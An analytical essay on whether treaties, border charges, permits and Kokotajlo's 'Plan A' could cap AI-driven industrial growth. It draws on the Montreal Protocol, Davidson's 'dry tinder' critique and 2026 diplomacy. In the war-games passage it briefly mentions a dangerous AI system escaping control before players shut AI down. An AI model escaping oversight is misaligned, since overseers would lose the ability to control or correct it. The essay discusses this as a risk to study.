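The EU's carbon border charge applies to imports from January 2026, though importers don't start paying until 2027. It covers electricity, hydrogen and a few basic materials, including steel, cement and aluminium. If a foreign producer doesn't document its emissions, officials can use default figures. They could also use default figures for robot hours, but robots might help make almost any product, and a product's parts could come from dozens of factories.

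A more serious weakness is that an automated economy may not need foreign customers. It would grow fastest by using its own output to build more factories, and Binder expects it to manage without labour or supplies from the rest of the economy. Border charges would also not restrict weapons a country made for itself. Like an embargo, they would work best in the first few years, while the country still needed foreign equipment and money to pay for it.

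### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of trade rules that helped a global limit hold. It phased out CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer ones set up a fund to help them pay for the switch. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

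*Agreements Have a Clock* cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when joining and complying are in each country's interest. The Montreal Protocol fits this argument well, because its ban on trade with non-members made staying out less attractive and its fund for poorer countries made joining more attractive. Members of a robot treaty could copy both measures by refusing to sell chips and machine tools to outsiders and by sharing permit revenue with poorer members.

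But giving up CFCs was fairly cheap, because chemical companies found substitutes. There is no obvious substitute for an economy that doubles every year, so the trade penalties and payments would have to be far larger.

The Montreal Protocol survived more than five years of undetected cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Inspectors enforcing a limit on automated industry would have less time to catch cheating, because a secret industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years.

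### Whether a leader can slow down first

If followers depend on the leader, the leader may be able to slow everyone down by slowing itself. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that slowing American AI research might be the most effective way to slow Chinese research, because Chinese companies learn from American ones by copying ideas, training on the outputs of American models and, he assumes, benefiting from espionage.

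Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. A government that had already accepted costly limits would be more convincing when it asked others to do the same, and the limits would still be useful if the talks failed. He expects China to catch up only slightly in the meantime.

The argument is much weaker for factories. China already makes more industrial robots and power equipment than the United States, so its manufacturers could advance without copying American ones. An American cap on robots would mostly extend China's lead. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a loose cap that tightened automatically if China adopted the same one, and lapsed after a fixed period if it did not.

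### Plan A's bargain

In Plan A, the United States and China declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them, then keep building data centres while limiting what the chips do. The growing stock of chips creates a danger if the agreement ends. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, with many more chips.

Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. New chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States would also put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side tried to seize the other's buildings, the staff would probably wreck the chips rather than surrender them. Kokotajlo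 hopes that destroying chips in these ways would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

Host countries might refuse to accept foreign data centres. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could host them instead, since a host would gain money and some influence over AI.

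China might also refuse. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control of AI or decided they could not catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and doubts that a lead of this size would persuade a confident industrial power to accept such invasive terms. Kokotajlo responds that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so a stronger China would make the United States keener on one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, China may need less persuading to be cautious, but it may also see little reason to agree to put its data centres in Canada.

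Another objection is that Plan A has no agreed way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works, and American regulators want to ban the research. The two presidents threaten each other until they reach an agreement. According to the critique, governments would want proper rules before giving a rival power over their economies. Kokotajlo says he would welcome better rules, and that even the loose version is better than no deal. A cap on robots would cause fewer such disputes because negotiators can specify a number, though they would have to renegotiate whenever it needed to change.

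Countries might also cheat on an agreement. The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that such a project would not be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China might still sign and cheat, because slowing the United States down would be worth something in itself.

Plan A's own researchers give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, Rodriguez and Cox report. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

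His team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. The players quite often agree to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous system has escaped. In about ten of the games, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to try Plan A, and these went better on average. But in roughly two games, the players cut computing for years without learning much about safety, and then a new American government removed the limits. Players don't face voters or shareholders, so the games are more useful for finding ways a deal might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

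### Dry tinder

Arms treaties often end early. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Any limit on growth should therefore be judged partly by what happens after it collapses.

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A does badly on this test. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures. The tinder is the extra computing power, along with published but forbidden software methods that a cheat could start using at once. In the scenario, the world's AI computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so:

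speed-up = 5ⁿ, where n is the number of tenfold increases

Two tenfold increases give a speed-up of 25, and four give about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that some steps take a fixed time. More chips won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. That makes the 2040 figure doubtful, but extra chips would still speed up much of the work.

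Davidson is not convinced that compute destruction would prevent this. Inspectors might take days to notice a breach, and by then the cheat could have copied its best model to a safe place. His main doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters countries from launching nuclear weapons could, under Plan A, deter them from punishing a cheat, because they would lose their own data centres in return.

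This problem gets worse as economies come to depend on AI. If a country would lose 5% of everything it values by retaliating, retaliation makes sense when the chance that the cheating will destroy everything is above 5%, but if it would lose 60%, the chance has to be above 60%. Kokotajlo sees the growing loss as a reason for countries to stay in the deal, but it is also a reason for them to let cheating go unpunished.

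China would have a particular reason to hold back. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each also keeps some chips in storage, safe from attack. The United States owns 80% of these stored chips and China owns 8%. If every other chip were destroyed, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

The objection is stronger still for automated industry. Davidson points out that surviving robots could quickly rebuild the chip factories and data centres, so governments would have to destroy the robots and chip factories as well. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to drop export controls on its chips, and expects far heavier lobbying against destroying whole industries.

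Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call its rivals' bluff. He argues that even then the world would be better off than with no deal, because it would have had several more years to study AI safety in the open. He also wants destruction to be very costly, so that no government would use it over an ordinary trade dispute.

Davidson would rather stop building chip factories and data centres at first and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later more easily than they can take them away. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent a better algorithm. Kokotajlo also thinks spare computing power could be used to run safer but less efficient AI.

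An industrial treaty could start with a low cap on robots, which would keep some of its value even if countries later abandoned it. If the treaty collapsed when a country had 1 million robots, and the number then doubled every year, the country would need more than six years to reach 80 million. If the treaty had allowed 80 million, the country could already have had that many when the treaty collapsed.

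### Regulation as a brake on growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that regulating AI would block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They argue that the economic and military rewards would give governments strong reasons to allow it. Training AI also keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would eventually need surveillance on a scale nobody has attempted. They expect the result to resemble nuclear arms control, which has had some success but has not stopped the weapons from spreading.

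The record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is partly encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. But exceptions would do more to undermine limits on industrial growth, because one large country that refused to join could eventually outproduce all the countries that joined.

Erdil and Besiroglu also set a demanding test for regulation, which would have to keep growth close to historical rates for several decades. Most proposals aim only to slow automated industry for a while, and growth under Plan A would itself count as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay the effects of AI, and add that AI's reliance on huge data centres makes regulation look more practical than it did a decade earlier.

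### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments talked much more about controlling AI in late 2026, but none of the talks produced a limit on industrial growth. After a US-China summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

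US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google and Meta did not, nor did the United States and China, the countries with the most AI and the most robots.

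On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could at least bring the necessary countries together.

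These efforts fall far short of the "verified slowdown" that the AI Futures Project called for in July, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Semafor compared that plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put self-interest aside. Still, the incident channel could help with a later cap, because a government that spotted a suspicious factory could ask about it before assuming the worst. Governments can also change course quickly when frightened. Kokotajlo's example is the Trump administration, which opposed almost all AI regulation until it restricted Claude Fable.

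### Voters, dividends and lobbying

A cap also has to survive elections. An economy growing by 30% a year would more than double in three years, faster than any large country has ever grown. But it would then be only 27% of the size it could have reached by growing 100% a year. Voters could be richer than ever and still hear at every election that the cap was costing them almost three-quarters of their potential income. That message would be more persuasive if they could see a neighbouring country without a cap.

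Dividends would give voters something to lose if a government scrapped the permits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 1999, when the state asked whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, about 83% of voters said no. But a dividend doesn't always protect the policy that pays for it. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households, and the government abolished the charge in 2025. Drivers saw the cost whenever they bought petrol, while many people barely noticed the rebate. The cost of a robot permit would be less visible than the price of petrol, and Plan A's dividend would be much too large for people to overlook.

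The firms that lose from a cap will probably organise faster than the public that benefits from it. A company that expects to earn $50,000 a year from each extra robot, after paying for the permit, would gain $5 billion a year by adding 100,000. It could spend a tiny fraction of that on lobbying and still outspend every group that defended the cap. Legislators could make it harder to raise the cap suddenly by setting the number of permits several years ahead and requiring a large majority to increase it.

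### The power to issue permits

Whoever controls the permits could decide which firms and regions grow. An official could delay a critic's permits or order extra inspections of a rival's factories. Auctions with published rules would limit this, because the highest bidders would win whatever the official thought of them. But someone would still have to set the total number of permits and decide who had broken the rules.

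Inspections would also give governments another kind of power. If most businesses and political campaigns relied on AI, governments could read much of what they were planning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says Plan A would fully protect the privacy of AI use on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that protection. Kokotajlo replies that the plan could work with much more private computing, and that concentrated power would be a bigger danger without a deal.

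A commenter on the critique argued that any government able to carry out a plan with safeguards could carry out the same plan without them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government would not simply take over the AI companies. Both dangers exist without a cap, but a cap would give the government a list of all large owners of robots and a legal reason to enter their factories.

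Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress could supervise a president's power over AI companies. Robot permits would need similar checks. A legislature could set the total number of permits, one agency could run the auctions and another could inspect the factories, and firms could appeal to an ordinary court. An official who wanted to punish a firm would then need the help of people who answered to someone else.
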